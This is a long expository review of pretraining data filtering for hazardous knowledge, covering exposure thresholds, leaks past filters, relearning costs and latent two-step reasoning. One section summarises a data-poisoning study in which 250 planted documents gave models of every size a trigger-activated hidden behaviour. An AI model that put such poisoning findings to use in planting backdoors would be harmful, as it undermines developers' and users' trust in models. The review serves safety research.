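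The count rule is incomplete, because a model can see a fact many times without learning it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mixture of web text and 320,000 invented biographies. The model could recall almost none of the biographies when they made up a quarter of the text or less, but recall rose quickly as their share increased above 30 percent. Longer training barely helped. At a 20 percent share, recall was still close to zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on four times as many biographies, had also learned almost nothing after about 200 exposures to each.

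Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. Suppose an ideal learner has a limited number of bits and uses each one where it lowers the average loss most. A bit used for a fact saves one bit of loss every time the fact comes up, so its value is the fact's frequency, f. A bit used for general web text becomes less valuable as capacity grows, because a larger model has already stored the most useful patterns. If M is the capacity and the part of the web-text loss that a model can reduce shrinks as A/M^α, the next bit is worth αA/M^(α+1). So, when the facts are a small part of the data, the learner should store a fact only if

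f > αA / M^(α+1)

Below that frequency, the model's capacity is always better used on something else. This is compatible with the earlier estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model has ample room for biographical facts about a million people, because everything else on the web competes for that room.

The formula predicts that the threshold frequency falls in proportion to 1/M^1.28, where M is model size. In the researchers' test with 10,000 biographies of widely varying frequency, it fell in proportion to about 1/M^1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts roughly 14 times rarer. In three families of released models, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, larger models also answered questions about less popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views.

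*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found across 16 models that recall of scholarly references also depended on model size and topic frequency. This evidence is weaker because the study had to estimate frequency from a publication database, and the larger models may also have had better training data.

Lu and Zhang's tiny model learned most facts after 100 exposures, while Gu's somewhat larger one failed after 3,000. The results look much more consistent if we compare the average amount of text between exposures:

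| Study | Model size | Exposures per fact | Tokens between exposures | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Zhang | about 40 million | 100 | 10 million | about 80% |
| Lu and Zhang | about 40 million | 8 | 125 million | low |
| Gu and colleagues | 70 million | about 3,000 | about 170 million | near zero |
| Gu and colleagues | 410 million | about 200 | about 640 million | near zero |

In Gu's 70-million-parameter model, recall began to rise when a biography appeared about once every 100 million tokens. If the measured slope holds, a model a hundred times larger could learn a fact that appeared about once every 20 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of about that size on 550 billion tokens. If 50 documents about a fact had leaked into that run, one would have appeared every 11 billion tokens, just often enough for the model to learn the fact. This extrapolation is very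 rough and could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the same 50 documents would be 300 billion tokens apart on average and, under the share rule, far too rare for a model of that size. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in this way. For the same number of copies, their models memorised less on nearly every test when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. But dilution works only if the extra text doesn't contain the fact, which is likely for a stray password. If the fact is common on the web, collecting 27 times as much web text will bring in roughly 27 times as many documents that state it, and 27 times as many leaks.

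The sharp threshold may be compatible with the smooth curve that Christoph and colleagues found. Gu's biographies all had the same format and, in the main experiments, the same frequency, so the model crossed the threshold for all of them at once. Real facts vary in frequency and difficulty. If each has its own threshold, an average over thousands of them will look smooth. Gu and colleagues also expect a smooth average, and argue that thresholds still apply to individual facts.

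Their results also suggest that the distribution of leaks matters. When they halved the number of people but kept the total amount of biographical text fixed, so that each biography appeared twice as often, a 410-million-parameter model went from recalling almost nothing to recalling 37 percent. In a separate test on real Wikipedia biographies, adding very short restatements of the key facts increased the number a model learned by up to 20 times. A model may therefore learn nothing if a filter misses a few documents about every target fact, but could learn a handful of facts if the same amount of missed text is all about them. A leaked table or list could be especially damaging, because it states many facts in few words.

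### Why 250 planted documents were enough

The strongest evidence that the number of documents matters, rather than their share of the training data, comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used a harmless behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

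This result conflicts with the share rule less than it seems to, because Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more data. They gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard recipe for getting the most from a given amount of computation. By Gu's measurements, the threshold frequency falls as 1/M^1.15, while the amount of text grows as M. The number of exposures needed should therefore fall as 1/M^0.15, or by only about a third over the whole range of sizes, because larger models' greater ability to learn nearly offsets the dilution from the extra text.

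Developers often train on far more text than the recipe prescribes. The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier had 15 trillion tokens, over 90 times as many. It would need over 90 times as many exposures to learn a fact as it would under the recipe if the share rule holds, but no more if the count rule holds. Souly and colleagues ran a limited test of this by training their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of planted documents still mattered much more than their share. Wei and colleagues, who inserted ordinary passages and facts, found that training on five times as much text had a clear effect.

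This is probably because a trigger is easier to learn than a fact. The trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so no other text teaches the model to predict something different after it. The planted documents all teach the same simple response, and the test uses the exact phrase that the model trained on. A question about an ordinary fact may use words that the leaked documents never used, and the name it asks about may appear in thousands of other documents on unrelated subjects.

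However, the rest of the training data often makes ordinary facts easier to guess, which it doesn't do for an arbitrary trigger. A model may therefore learn a fact from fewer than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues also say they tested only a narrow set of behaviours, and that more complex ones may need more documents.

### Does later training wash out early leaks?

Chang and colleagues estimated that the gain from an exposure disappears after about 90 billion tokens of other text, or after only 2 to 3 billion when each training step uses much less text. The 50 leaks in a 550-billion-token run are 11 billion tokens apart. Under the forgetting rule, they would build on one another in the first set-up but have no lasting effect in the second.

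The spacing of exposures matters even when their total number is the same. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted examples of an artificial task into the training data of OLMo models, either one per training step or in bunches of up to 100 separated by long gaps. The longer the gaps, the worse the models did on the task at the end of training. Small models improved after each bunch but lost that progress before the next one, because updates from ordinary text overwrote it. Larger models kept more of their progress. They had already learned the common patterns well, so ordinary text caused smaller changes to the parameters that the rare task relied on.

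The tasks had an underlying rule, such as putting arbitrary symbols in order, so the result may not carry over exactly to facts. If it does, filtering would be less effective, because developers usually shuffle their training data, which spreads the leaks fairly evenly and gives a large model the best chance to accumulate them.

Leaked text is much less of a problem if it appears only early in training. Wei and colleagues trained several 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the sensitive text during only one part of the run. Text inserted only in the first quarter was not memorised by the end of the run, while inserting it only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the same text over the whole run.

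Developers can't deliberately put leaked documents first, because nobody knows which ones they are. But they could put the riskiest sources first, or filter most strictly near the end of training, when developers often add more scientific text. One of O'Brien's versions used a looser filter for that stage, although its hazard scores didn't clearly rise.

Models can still retain what they learn early in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) examined text that the Pythia models, another open series, could recite word for word, and found that much of this memorisation formed very early in pretraining. Disabling a small set of parameters that were influential at that stage removed memorised text from the finished model. The study also found signs that repeated exposure protects against forgetting, which may explain why this text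 survived when Wei's early insertions did not. Planted behaviours also seem to fade slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the behaviour weakened at a rate that varied between runs, for reasons they couldn't establish.

Forgetting also doesn't restore the model to the state it would have been in without the leak. Marosi and Antal trained chess models on a skill, then continued training without examples of it. They found that these models could relearn the skill with a small fraction of the data needed by a model that had never learned it.

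### Varied wording and guessable facts

A model learns a fact better from fifty documents that state it in different ways than from fifty copies of one press release. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on repeated identical statements with training on varied ones. Models that saw only the repeated statement often learned roughly what the answer was, but they did worse on questions that required them to apply the fact, combine it with something else or reason about what would follow if it were different. Wei and colleagues found something similar with biographies. With many repetitions, their 8-billion-parameter model answered better from a person's name alone if it had trained on paraphrases instead of exact copies.

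Most developers already remove duplicate pages, so the documents that leak through a filter will tend to differ from one another. They may also be worded unusually, since unusual wording is one reason a filter misses a document. For both reasons, it is risky to apply exposure counts from experiments that used exact copies.

How many exposures a fact needs also depends on how probable the model rated it beforehand. In the earlier Zorgon example, the name started at 1 in 10,000 and each exposure in effect doubled its chance, so it would need about 12 exposures to reach even odds. A name that started at 1 in 10 would need only two or three. The doubling is a simplification, but it shows why a fact that fits the rest of the training data might need very few leaks.

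*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) supports this with measurements from fine-tuning. Before training a model on a set of texts, the researchers measured how well it already predicted each text and how much a single training step on that text improved the prediction. Both measurements helped to explain which texts the model later memorised. It already predicted some of these texts well, and it learned a lot from others in one step.

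A developer could use such a test to find the target facts a model is closest to learning, and filter documents containing them more strictly. But a capable model that understands general biology well may need fewer leaked documents to learn a hazardous fact than experiments with invented names suggest.

### The first errors cost the most

All of this concerns individual facts, but a developer usually wants to keep out a whole subject and can't count the leaks for each fact in it. Rathi and Radford tested how well filtering keeps out medical knowledge as the filter becomes less accurate. Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of the tokens in a balanced test set. They randomly reversed some of its decisions, which let more medical tokens through and removed more harmless ones. Reversing 5 percent of the decisions, for example, raises the error rate from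 11 to about 15 percent. They then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data.

Small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective at first, but made little difference once the rate was high. Effectiveness here means how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. We'd expect this pattern if the first few exposures teach the most, as they did in the experiments with logarithmic learning curves. So improving a filter's recall from 98 to 99 percent could help more than improving it from 80 to 90 percent.

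The experiment may not reflect how real filters fail. Random errors let through medical tokens from across the whole corpus, so the model gets some exposure to almost every medical fact. A real classifier tends to repeat the same mistake, so it would remove all the documents about some facts and let through many about others.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its cut-off, so that it removes anything slightly suspicious. When Rathi and Radford did this, the models got worse at medicine relative to everything else, and losing the text hurt larger models less. But the stricter filters made the models' predictions worse on all subjects. The researchers also warn that models much larger than theirs might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that any filter misses.

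A leak can matter even if it is too small to teach a model a skill. Marosi and Antal trained some small chess models with 3 percent of the usual training signal for responding to check, and others with none. When they later restored the full signal, the models that had kept 3 percent needed a quarter as much further training to learn the skill as those that had none. A developer who publishes a model's weights should therefore worry about leaks even when the model fails every test of the target knowledge.

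## Does filtering hold up as models improve?

In their medical experiments, Rathi and Radford found that filtering seemed to get stronger with scale by one measure and weaker by another. As their models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones in medicine. But when they trained the filtered models on medical text, the larger ones needed less of it, as a share of their pretraining data, to catch up.

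Both trends can hold because one measures how far behind a model is while the text is missing, and the other measures how much text it would need to catch up. The studies also divide their results by different quantities, which explains some of the apparent disagreement.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

In Rathi and Radford's largest models, removing tokens harmed medical predictions as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computation would have, and filtering documents harmed them as much as a 30-fold cut. Both effects grew with scale because extra computation improved medical predictions more slowly in the filtered models than in unfiltered ones.

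A 7,000-fold slowdown measures a difference in computation, not in how much medicine the model knows. Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in computation. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in computation cuts an unfiltered model's medical loss by a fifth. Three such increases cut it roughly in half, so a filtered model with twice the loss of an unfiltered one trained with the same computation would have a thousandfold slowdown.

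The 1/7,000 figure is also rough, because it appears to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model trained. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so that model used around 1/900 of the largest one's computation.

### Comparing models at the same stage

A larger model trained on more text is better at almost everything, so comparing models by size mixes the effect of the filter with general progress. Marosi and Antal separated the two by comparing models at equal background loss, which is prediction error on held-out text that excludes the filtered material. If two models predict everything else equally well, a difference in the skill the filter targets should come from the missing training data.

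They withheld skills by target thinning. A target is a token that the model trains to predict, and thinning keeps only a fixed fraction of the targets that teach a particular skill. All the text stays in the model's input, as with loss masking. In chess, the skill was getting out of check, which comes up in about 7 percent of positions. The score was the probability that a model gave to legal escapes, as a share of the total it gave to legal escapes and to moves that leave the king under attack.

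They ran similar tests on the board game Othello, chemical structures written as strings of characters, nested brackets, and web text. The skills tested on web text included choosing between "is" and "are" and naming the capitals of countries. The chess models had up to 3 billion parameters and the web-text models up to 7 billion.

A chess model with 9.7 million parameters learned the skill later when it was trained on only 10 percent of the check targets. By the time it scored 70 percent, its background loss was 0.40 nats lower than a fully taught model's had been at that score. A nat is about 1.44 bits. Removing the same number of targets at random caused no delay. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the delay stayed between 0.29 and 0.49 nats and showed almost no trend with model size.

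The researchers also removed whole games that contained a check, leaving the same density of check positions as in the thinned data. This produced 78 to 87 percent of the delay that thinning caused, so thinning is a reasonable stand-in for document filtering, at least in chess.

### Deriving the gap

Marosi and Antal derived a formula for how far thinning sets a model back. For a given position where the king is in check, the model learns how to respond partly from the skill's own targets and partly from the rest of the training data. They call the second contribution corpus support, τ, and measure it relative to what the model learns from the full set of the skill's own targets. If τ is 0.1, the model learns a tenth as much from the rest of the data.

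The derivation assumes that the model's predictions match how often each move follows similar positions in training, with thinned targets counting for less. It also assumes that the skill's own targets never support a move that leaves the king under attack. Let f be the fraction of targets kept.

- Support for legal escapes comes from both sources, so it is proportional to f + τ.
- Support for moves that leave the king under attack comes only from the rest of the data, so it is the same whatever f is. Call it u.
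- The odds of a legal escape are therefore (f + τ) / u. For a fully taught model, f is 1 and the odds are (1 + τ) / u.

Dividing the thinned model's odds by the fully taught model's odds cancels u. The natural logarithm of the result is the shift in log odds:

shift = ln[(f + τ) / (1 + τ)]

Log odds are measured in logits, and a drop of one logit divides the odds by about 2.7. When f is zero, the ratio of the odds is τ / (1 + τ), so the researchers could work out τ by comparing a never-taught model with a fully taught one at the same background loss.

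Suppose a fully taught model gives legal escapes a 90 percent chance at some position, or odds of 9 to 1, and another model kept 10 percent of the targets. If τ is 0.155, the odds are multiplied by 0.255 / 1.155, or 0.22, which reduces them to about 2 to 1, a 67 percent chance. If τ is 0.015, the multiplier is 0.115 / 1.015, or 0.11, and the chance is about 50 percent.

Marosi and Antal measured roughly these values in chess early in training (at a background loss of 2.8 nats) and late in training (1.85 nats). The table adds a model that kept none of the targets.

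| Targets kept | Chance of a legal escape, τ = 0.155 | Chance of a legal escape, τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 90% |
| 10 percent | 67% | 50% |
| None | 55% | 12% |

The table holds the fully taught model at 90 percent to isolate the effect of τ, but in the experiment both kinds of model improved between the two stages. The fully taught model's overall odds of escaping check grew fivefold, while the never-taught model's grew 1.5-fold. A filtered model can therefore keep getting better at a withheld skill while falling further behind a fully taught one.

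This explains Rathi and Radford's first trend. Corpus support falls as models make progress, and larger models usually make more progress, but corpus support didn't depend on model size itself.

The formula also implies that the gap stops widening if the filter misses some targets. As τ approaches zero, the shift approaches ln f, so a model trained with 10 percent of the targets would always have at least a tenth of the fully taught model's odds, while a perfect filter leaves no such floor. In chess, as background loss fell from 2.6 to 1.8 nats, the gap grew by 1.39 logits for models trained with no targets but by only 0.22 for models trained with 30 percent of them. This may be one reason document filtering, which leaves medical remarks in otherwise harmless pages, did so much worse than token removal in Rathi and Radford's largest models.

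### What the rest of the data teaches

A 64-million-parameter chess model that was never trained to predict moves made in check put 48 percent of its probability on moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2 percent for a model trained on those positions too. Among the legal replies, its top-ranked move matched the move actually played 64 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the fully taught model and 30 percent by chance. It had learned a lot about which moves players prefer, but not that it had to deal with the check.

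Some of this support came from closely related positions, where the king isn't in check but moving the wrong piece would expose it. When Marosi and Antal removed the targets for those positions too, corpus support fell by 63 percent, compared with 19 or 33 percent when they removed random groups of positions. A developer could similarly weaken corpus support for hazardous knowledge by filtering out related subjects, but would lose more of the useful science.

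### Where the formula fails

The formula was very accurate for getting out of check. Without any fitted parameters, it had a typical error of 0.04 logits for the smallest models tested and 0.09 for 64-million-parameter models, some of which kept only 1 percent of the targets. For country capitals at 7 billion parameters, its typical error was 0.14 logits, compared with 0.61 for a calculation that ignored corpus support, but that test covered only models that kept 30 percent of the targets.

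It did worse on other skills. It was off by 0.26 to 0.80 logits on five skills in Othello, chemical strings and web text. On one bracket skill it was off by 1.7 logits, which makes the odds wrong by a factor of more than five. Fitting both τ and a second number, the sensitivity, at each background loss reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42 logits.

The sensitivity is needed because a test score combines many positions. A shift in log odds barely changes the probability where a model is almost certain, so the overall score moves less than the formula predicts for a single position. The researchers could calculate this effect for chess from the fully taught model, but had to fit it for the other skills.

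Even in chess, the formula's success doesn't confirm every step of its derivation, which gives each position its own τ. When Marosi and Antal used those separate values, the typical error for the smallest models was 0.20 logits, five times as large as with a single τ for all positions.

Measurements from small models can still help predict the delay in larger ones. Those from models trained on web text, with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, predicted the delays of six thinned skills at 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.058 nats.

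### How cheaply a model catches up

To study the second trend, Marosi and Antal took chess models that had never trained on check targets, restored all or some of the targets at different points in training, and counted the tokens until the models put 60 percent of their probability on legal moves. The acquisition cost is this count divided by the tokens a model of the same size needs to reach that level from scratch. With all the targets restored, it was only 0.10 to 0.78 percent for the most advanced checkpoints, or 3.1 to 7.5 percent if the count includes a short warm-up before the targets returned.

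The number of tokens a never-taught model needed to reach the required level depended mainly on its general progress. The researchers measured this progress by how well a model taught from the start would perform at the same background loss. If that model would only just have reached the required level, the never-taught model needed 24 to 38 percent of the tokens needed from scratch, depending on the domain. For each logit by which the taught model would have exceeded the level, this share fell about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold in chemical strings. In chess, it was about 30 percent at the level itself, 2 percent one logit above it, and 0.2 percent two logits above.

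So as models improve, the gap widens but also becomes easier to close. This trend didn't hold in Othello, where the models learned the withheld skill within about eight training steps almost regardless of where they started.

To test whether more advanced models simply learn anything faster, the researchers made a scrambled version of the rule, replacing each correct move with another according to a fixed scheme. Models trained from scratch needed almost the same number of tokens to learn either version. Models that already knew other chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one.

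General learning ability still explains part of the reduction in tokens. At the last checkpoint of the 9.7-million-parameter model, learning the real rule took 0.8 percent of the tokens needed from scratch, and learning the scrambled one took about 10 percent. Prior training reduced the tokens needed for even an arbitrary rule by a factor of about ten, and for the real rule by roughly another factor of 13.

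In the 64-million-parameter models, restoring the targets at one checkpoint also changed the parameters by only about 1.5 percent of their overall size. The researchers then added the same change to later checkpoints without further training, which raised the probability of legal moves from between 37 and 48 percent to around 60 percent. The corresponding change for the scrambled rule soon stopped working at later checkpoints. Evidently, the later models still had the general chess knowledge that the first change relied on.

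A low test score is a poor guide to how close a model is to learning a skill. Among models that scored near the bottom on the withheld skill, Marosi and Antal tried to predict which of two would catch up with less training. The scores predicted this correctly 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while the measure of general progress did so 85 percent of the time. A developer who finds that a filtered model fails an exam on the target knowledge still doesn't know how much text the model would need to learn it.

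### Capitals and Rust at 7 billion parameters

The researchers repeated the test with capital cities in 7-billion-parameter models. The models read ordinary text that named the capitals but were not trained to predict those names. The target was for a model to assign the right answer 20 percent of the probability among 102 possible answers. Models trained to predict all the names reached it after about 1.65 billion tokens.

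Two models trained from different random starts had the targets returned to their training at different checkpoints. From the last checkpoint, they reached the goal with 1.8 and 1.1 percent of the tokens needed when training from scratch. From the two checkpoints before that, they needed 11 to 22 percent. From the three earliest, neither reached the goal within 592 million tokens, more than a third of the amount needed from scratch. Learning a scrambled list of capitals from the last checkpoint took 12 times as many tokens as learning the real list, compared with only 1.3 times as many from scratch.

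Since the capitals stayed in the input, the models could have learned a lot about them indirectly. The test with Rust, a programming language, is closer to real filtering. Marosi and Antal removed documents until only 3 percent of the usual Rust text remained. The filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an unfiltered model. They then continued training on unfiltered text.

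| Share of the accuracy gap closed | Tokens of ordinary text after the filter was lifted | As a share of the tokens from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.4 million | 2.1% |
| Three quarters | 40 million | 3.4% |
| Nine tenths | 341 million | 13% |

The last column understates how much Rust text the filtered model needed to catch up, because it leaves out the text that had already leaked through the filter. Including that text, the filtered model had read 28 percent as much Rust when half the gap had closed as the unfiltered model had read when it reached the same accuracy. Nearly all the Rust the filtered model had read by then was text that had leaked through earlier.

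The ability to write working code also returned much later than the ability to predict Rust terms. The researchers had the models write short programs and checked how many compiled, meaning that they were valid enough for a computer to translate and run. At first, 18 percent of the filtered model's programs compiled. After another 126 million tokens, the model had closed well over half of the accuracy gap, but still only 20 percent of its programs compiled. That share reached 37 percent after 500 million tokens, close to the unfiltered model's 41 percent.

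Size alone didn't make it easier for models to learn what filtering had removed. The researchers trained 12 models with 20 to 300 million parameters, each without documents about astronomy, code in Rust or text in Chinese. Eleven of them later closed half the gap left by filtering with 1.9 to 7.5 percent of the relevant text they would have needed if trained from scratch. This share showed no trend with size.

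### Why 300 million tokens weren't enough

These results seem to conflict with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted further training on 300 million tokens about the missing biology. Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens is only 0.055 percent of the 550 billion used in pretraining, whereas their Rust model's further training used up to 13 percent as many tokens as its earlier training.

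But those percentages are based on different kinds of text. The biology models' 300 million tokens all came from papers on the target subject, which the models read twice. The Rust model's 500 million tokens were ordinary text, of which only about 1.1 million (0.22 percent) were Rust. The biology models therefore received more than 250 times as much target text, so a small share of pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

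The kind of knowledge probably matters more. Rust code constantly repeats the same terms and rules, while the biology test covers many separate facts, and the papers may not state all of them. The tests also differ, because O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers to questions, which may lag behind text prediction as working Rust code did. They also used a single learning rate (the size of the parameter changes at each step), while Rathi and Radford chose the rate that restored each model fastest. No experiment has separated these explanations.

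A newer study helps explain why Rathi and Radford's share shrank. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a way to suppress medical knowledge during pretraining, and trained ordinary document-filtered models for comparison. Those filtered models needed very little further training to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. The smallest, with 113 million parameters, needed 130,000 tokens, and the largest, with 1.03 billion, needed 100,000. As a share of pretraining, this fell about twelvefold, mostly because pretraining itself grew ninefold.

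A model probably couldn't learn much medicine from 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short book. Further training on medical papers also teaches a model their style and layout, and the unfiltered model didn't get this extra training before the comparison. Matching the unfiltered model's loss therefore doesn't show that the filtered model had regained its medical knowledge.

The language-model studies measure four different quantities:

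| Study | What it measures | What it divides by | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Computation used to train the filtered model | Computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss | Rises with size |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical text needed to match the unfiltered model's loss | All pretraining text | Falls with size |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical text needed to match the unfiltered model's loss | Nothing | Nearly flat after document filtering |
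| Marosi and Antal | Tokens needed to reach a set level of skill | Tokens needed from scratch | Falls with general progress |

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that larger models of protein sequences improved more per training step but needed more computation to fully regain the performance they had lost to filtering. They had lost more, and each step takes more computation in a larger model.

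For someone trying to undo the filter on a downloaded model, the total amount of target text and computation needed matters more than how large those amounts are relative to pretraining. A falling share doesn't by itself mean that the filter has become easier to undo.

### Could a very capable model learn from a few leaks?

If Rathi and Radford's warning about much larger models and leaks is right, filtering might work better as models grow, up to some scale, and then get worse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

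The experiments show no such reversal. In chess, keeping 10 percent of the targets delayed the skill by nearly the same amount of background loss at every size up to 3 billion parameters. But with a constant delay, a good enough model still eventually learns the skill.

Under the formula, this could happen without any sudden change. Suppose a filter leaves 1 percent of the targets and corpus support is close to zero, so the filtered model has a hundredth of the fully taught model's odds of being right. If the fully taught model is right 90 percent of the time, the filtered one is right about 8 percent of the time. If the fully taught model reaches 99.9 percent, the filtered one reaches about 91 percent. The gap in log odds is the same in both cases, but the filter offers little protection in the second.

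This example assumes that the formula holds for much stronger models and that the fully taught model keeps improving. It applies best to a skill that models learn from many examples. For a single obscure fact, the leaks may be too rare for the model to learn it, although the evidence on exposure suggests that larger models can learn rarer facts.

Filtering also works less well when it starts late. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that leaving the first 40 percent of training unfiltered made filtering about ten times less effective, measured by the compute slowdown. A developer therefore can't count on later training to undo a large amount of early exposure.

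All these models are far from the frontier. None of the filtered language models had more than about 7 billion parameters. Marosi and Antal's largest model trained on fewer than 4 billion tokens, which is about half a token per parameter, while the standard is about 20.

By contrast, OpenAI's figures imply that GPT-6 Astra trained on at least 18 times as much text as the models in the biology experiment and 2,500 times as much as those in the Rust experiment. The largest open-weight model in Li's survey has 1.6 trillion parameters, over 200 times as many as any filtered language model discussed here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers don't yet fully understand how training data produces new capabilities, which makes it risky to extend these trends so far.

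## Can a model combine permitted facts into a withheld one?

Filtering removes text that states the target knowledge, but the remaining text may still imply it. Suppose a developer wants a model not to know where a novelist lives, and a filter removes every document that says she lives in Whitby. One of the remaining documents mentions that she shares a house with a baker called Tom Hale. Another, about local bakers, says that Hale lives in Whitby. The filter's recall is 100 percent, but anyone who has read these two documents can work out where she lives.

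More generally, the filter removes every statement that A leads to C but leaves "A leads to B" and "B leads to C". B, here Hale, is the bridge entity. A two-step question, such as "Where does the novelist's housemate live?", depends on the bridge entity without naming it.

A model can combine the two facts in writing. If the user lets it reason before it answers, it can write that the novelist lives with Tom Hale, then that Hale lives in Whitby, and then give the answer. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. In latent composition, the model combines the facts internally and answers "Whitby" straight away. A model can also use both methods together. Allen-Zhu points out in a November 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* that a model that combines two facts within each written step could reason twice as deep in the same number of steps.

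### Two lookups in one pass

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts the numbers that represent the token. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. In the standard account of latent composition, the lower layers retrieve the bridge entity and the upper layers retrieve the fact about it. The lower layers would turn "the novelist's housemate" into an internal representation of Hale, and the upper layers would use it to retrieve Whitby.

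This can fail even when the model has stored both facts. The layers always run in the same order, and training may have stored Hale's home town only in the lower ones. If so, the model has already passed those layers by the time it identifies Hale, and it can't look up where he lives. Writing out "Tom Hale" avoids this problem because the name then becomes part of the input and passes through the lower layers.

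The bridge entity, Hale, is also the output of one fact and the input to the other: the model learns to produce his name when it learns who the novelist lives with, and to start from his name when it learns that he lives in Whitby. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) suggests that a representation suited to producing a name may not be suited to looking up facts about the person.

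An earlier experiment suggests that models often have the right information too late to use it. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) describes how researchers copied an internal representation from a later layer into an earlier one, which recovered the correct answer to up to 66 percent of the questions the model had got wrong.

For longer questions, it is less clear that models work through the steps in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with two to four steps that Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J had answered correctly. They copied the model's internal state at a given layer into a separate prompt and had the model continue from there, which can reveal what entity the state represents. In Llama 3's two-step questions, the bridge entity first appeared at around layer 5 on average and the answer at around layer 10, as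 the standard account predicts. But in four-step questions, the final answer appeared at around layer 4, before the first bridge entity, which appeared between layers 5 and 6.

Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and the upper layers pick out the relevant one. For example, a question that ends by asking for a capital city could make several capitals more likely before the model has identified the country.

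However, an answer that is detectable early may have little effect on what the model finally says. Disrupting the early signals at the end of the question affected GPT-J's answers more than disrupting the signals at the subject's name. In Llama 3, it had much less effect than disrupting those at the name. Llama 3, the stronger model, may therefore still work mostly in order.

### Composition or a shortcut?

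A model can sometimes answer a two-step question without combining facts. Balesni and colleagues give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Many documents about the song also mention Yoko Ono, so a model could connect her to it without identifying John Lennon as the performer. Researchers call this a shortcut. A lucky guess can also look like combining facts. For example, a model that has no information about a man called Giovanni Rossi could still guess from his name that the capital of his home country is Rome.

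A developer would want to know which of these is happening. Documents that create a direct link between the song and Ono mention both, so a filter designed to hide that link could find them. Composition would still work even if the filter removed all of these documents.

Researchers can try to exclude shortcuts by searching the training text and dropping any question whose first and last items appear together in it. They can also drop questions that a model gets right when part of the question is missing, since the model must be guessing. But companies rarely publish their training data, and even with access, searching so much text reliably is hard.

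Without such checks, models can seem fairly good at latent composition. By the counts in Liu's study, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 59 percent of the two-step questions for which it got every separate fact right. The figure was 41 percent for both three-step and four-step questions. If the model were retrieving one fact after another, we'd expect a fourth step to make the questions harder, so shortcuts probably account for some of the correct answers.

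### Learning two invented facts

Invented facts rule out shortcuts because nobody has written about them before. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They wrote 693 such pairs, with 30 wordings of each fact, and always put the two facts in each pair in separate documents.

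For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included two-step questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both immediately and with the reasoning written out. This gave the models plenty of practice at the task. The researchers then tested the models on two-step questions about the other 243 pairs.

All four models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. But when they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two models whose answer probabilities could be inspected showed no sign of partial progress either. On average, they gave the correct city no higher probability than a city taken at random from the other answers.

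If the only problem were the order in which the layers stored the two facts, the models should have answered about half the questions correctly, because the facts would often be in the right order by chance. To test this, Balesni and colleagues trained the first fact of each pair into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second into higher ones, but the model still failed. They also trained it directly to represent the bridge entity at layer 10, which it learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones.

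The models did better when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. When the facts share a training document, Russ and Showing appear close together, so a model can learn to connect them directly. A filter should therefore treat a document that contains both halves of a withheld fact as if it stated the whole fact.

Llama 3 could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had to recall Scala's creator from pretraining. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, so it would have scored about 65 percent if it had combined them perfectly. It scored roughly 20 percent when it had to answer immediately.

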